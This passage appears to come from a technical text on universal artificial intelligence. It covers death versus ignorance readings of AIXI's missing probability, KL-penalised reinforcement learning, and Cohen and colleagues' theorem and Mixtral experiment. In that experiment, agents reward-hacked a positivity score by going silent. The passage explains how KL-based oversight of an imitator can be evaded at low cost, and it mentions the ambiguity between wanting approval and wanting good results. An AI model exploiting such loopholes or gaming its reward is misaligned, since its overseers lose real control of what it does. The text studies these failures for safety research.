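*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets missing probability, the shortfall when the probabilities of all possible next observations and rewards sum to less than 1, as the probability that the agent dies. It proves that a reward maximiser treats this shortfall exactly like a state with a reward of 0 forever, although this 0 appears nowhere in the agent's definition. Death is therefore the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. In a world that never stops, the same subtraction would not change the agent's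 behaviour.

Wyeth and Hutter propose a second answer, that a hypothesis may have stopped making predictions. The agent then doesn't know what will follow. The missing probability could belong to any continuation, and a cautious agent assumes the worst one.

The two readings can lead to different choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, button 1 always gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment stops. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1.

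Let V be the value of always pressing button 2. If the environment continues, the agent gets 2 × 1/2 = 1 and then faces the same situation at half the weight, for a total of 1 + V/2.

- **Death:** if the environment stops, the agent gets nothing more. V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ × 0, so V = 2/3, and the agent prefers button 1.
- **Ignorance:** if the environment stops, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, which is worth 1. V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ × 1, so V = 4/3, and the agent prefers button 2.

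In general, the ignorance reading gives each policy its lowest expected utility over all ways of distributing the missing probability, a quantity called the Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it equals AIXI's usual value when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. This makes the ignorance reading oddly sensitive to the list of possible rewards. If the designer added 0 to the list in the example, V would fall to 2/3 and the agent would switch to button 1, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

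The ignorance reading is easier to compute. Running a program for longer may reveal that a hypothesis continues further than previously found. Under the ignorance reading, this can only raise the estimated value, because any continuation is at least as good as the worst one. Under the death reading, the estimate can fall if living on is worse than dying. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the ignorance value is lower semicomputable for continuous, non-negative, lower semicomputable utility functions, and that the death value sometimes is not. This does not make a near-optimal agent any more computable, since the known limit-computable approximations need only a weaker property than lower semicomputability.

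Neither reading is firmly justified. The missing probability need not match the agent's real chance of death, and Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Normalising the mixture is another option.

### Staying close to a trusted predictor

If nobody can write down the right utility function, a designer might use an imperfect reward and limit how far the agent can go in pursuit of it. Developers of language models do this when they train a model with reinforcement learning but penalise it for departing from a base model that predicts human text. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β:

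KL(π‖β) = Σ(a) π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is in bits. An agent that always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability 1/1,024 incurs a penalty of 10 bits. If the base policy never takes the action, the penalty is infinite.

This method works like updating on evidence, with the base policy as the prior. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that training, carried out ideally, multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward and then rescales them. Suppose the base policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the probability of B rises to 0.1e² / (0.9 + 0.1e²), or about 45%.

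The guarantee is only as good as the base policy, which is an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. Suppose a person never deletes files, but an imitator trained on limited data gives deletion a probability of 1%. The imitation is good, since the person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes deletes files.

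The main theorem applies when the base policy is a Solomonoff-style mixture of hypotheses about how people act. Let E be an event that has never happened before.

1. For every hypothesis ν about people, the mixture contains another, ν′, that agrees with ν until E happens and then pursues the agent's utility almost as well as possible.
2. Describing ν′ takes only D bits more than describing ν. These bits specify E, the utility function and a number that sets how much utility to aim for.
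3. The two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data has changed their relative weights. The mixture therefore gives at least a share 2^(−D) of its probability to people becoming utility maximisers after E.
4. An agent that waits for E and then maximises utility pays at most about D bits in total, however long it acts afterwards.

If D is 30 and the agent acts for a million steps, its penalty averages at most 0.00003 bits per step. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument that the universal prior is malign relies on a similar gap between predicting well in the past and predicting well when it matters.

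Tightening the budget helps less than one might expect, because the agent can follow the bad policy with probability q and the base policy otherwise, which uses at most qD bits. With D = 30 and a lifetime budget of 3 bits, it can still follow the bad policy with probability 10%. To bring that probability below one in a million, the designer would have to reduce the budget below 0.00003 bits, which would leave almost no room for useful improvement either.

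The theorem does not show that near-maximal utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from other work, including the argument about the camera. The number in step 2 may also be complicated, and choosing a simpler one may mean settling for less utility.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the open model Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as judged by another model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each conversation.

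The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a reliable source of reward. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and maintaining it used little. In longer conversations with the same budget, the teacher sent empty messages at least as often.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

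The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple, because silence, the behaviour seen in the experiment, is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and they accept that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of a neural network. But they argue that if perfectly open-minded prediction causes the problem, better predictors may make it worse.

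*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that stopping training early may work about as well as an explicit KL penalty. It reports a finding that, at the same distance from the base model, explicit penalties produce higher measured reward but no higher true reward. Both methods limit distance from the imitator, so the theorem applies to both.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It considers a set of leading hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives "reply" 70% and "wait" 30%, and another gives "reply" 60%, "wait" 20% and "delete files" 20%. The imitator gives "reply" 60%, "wait" 20% and "delete files" 0%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person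 does. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the person.

The drawback is that the imitator must often ask for help, at least early on, as the pessimistic agent must ask its mentor. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, then under the theorem the imitator must keep hypotheses with a relative weight as low as about 10^(−303) to include the true one with 99% probability. Nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small ensemble of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

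### Where would the right utility come from?

The theorems about general utility functions take the function as given. They establish when an optimal policy exists and how hard its value is to compute, and they would apply equally to a function that assigned utility only to paper clips.

An agent that tried to learn the right function from people would still receive the evidence as percepts. A record of people expressing approval fits two hypotheses: that they want good results, and that they want to be told the results are good. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the box and the camera, with a person in place of the box.

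An agent also cannot infer people's goals just by watching what they do, because people may make mistakes. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and be good at planning, or may want to lose and be extremely bad at it. Both explanations predict the same moves, and it takes only a few bits to turn one into the other by reversing both the goal and the method of planning. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not in general pick out the reasonable one, so an agent cannot rely on a universal prior to find it, however much behaviour it observes. The agent needs an assumption about which of people's choices are mistakes, and so far its designers have to supply it.
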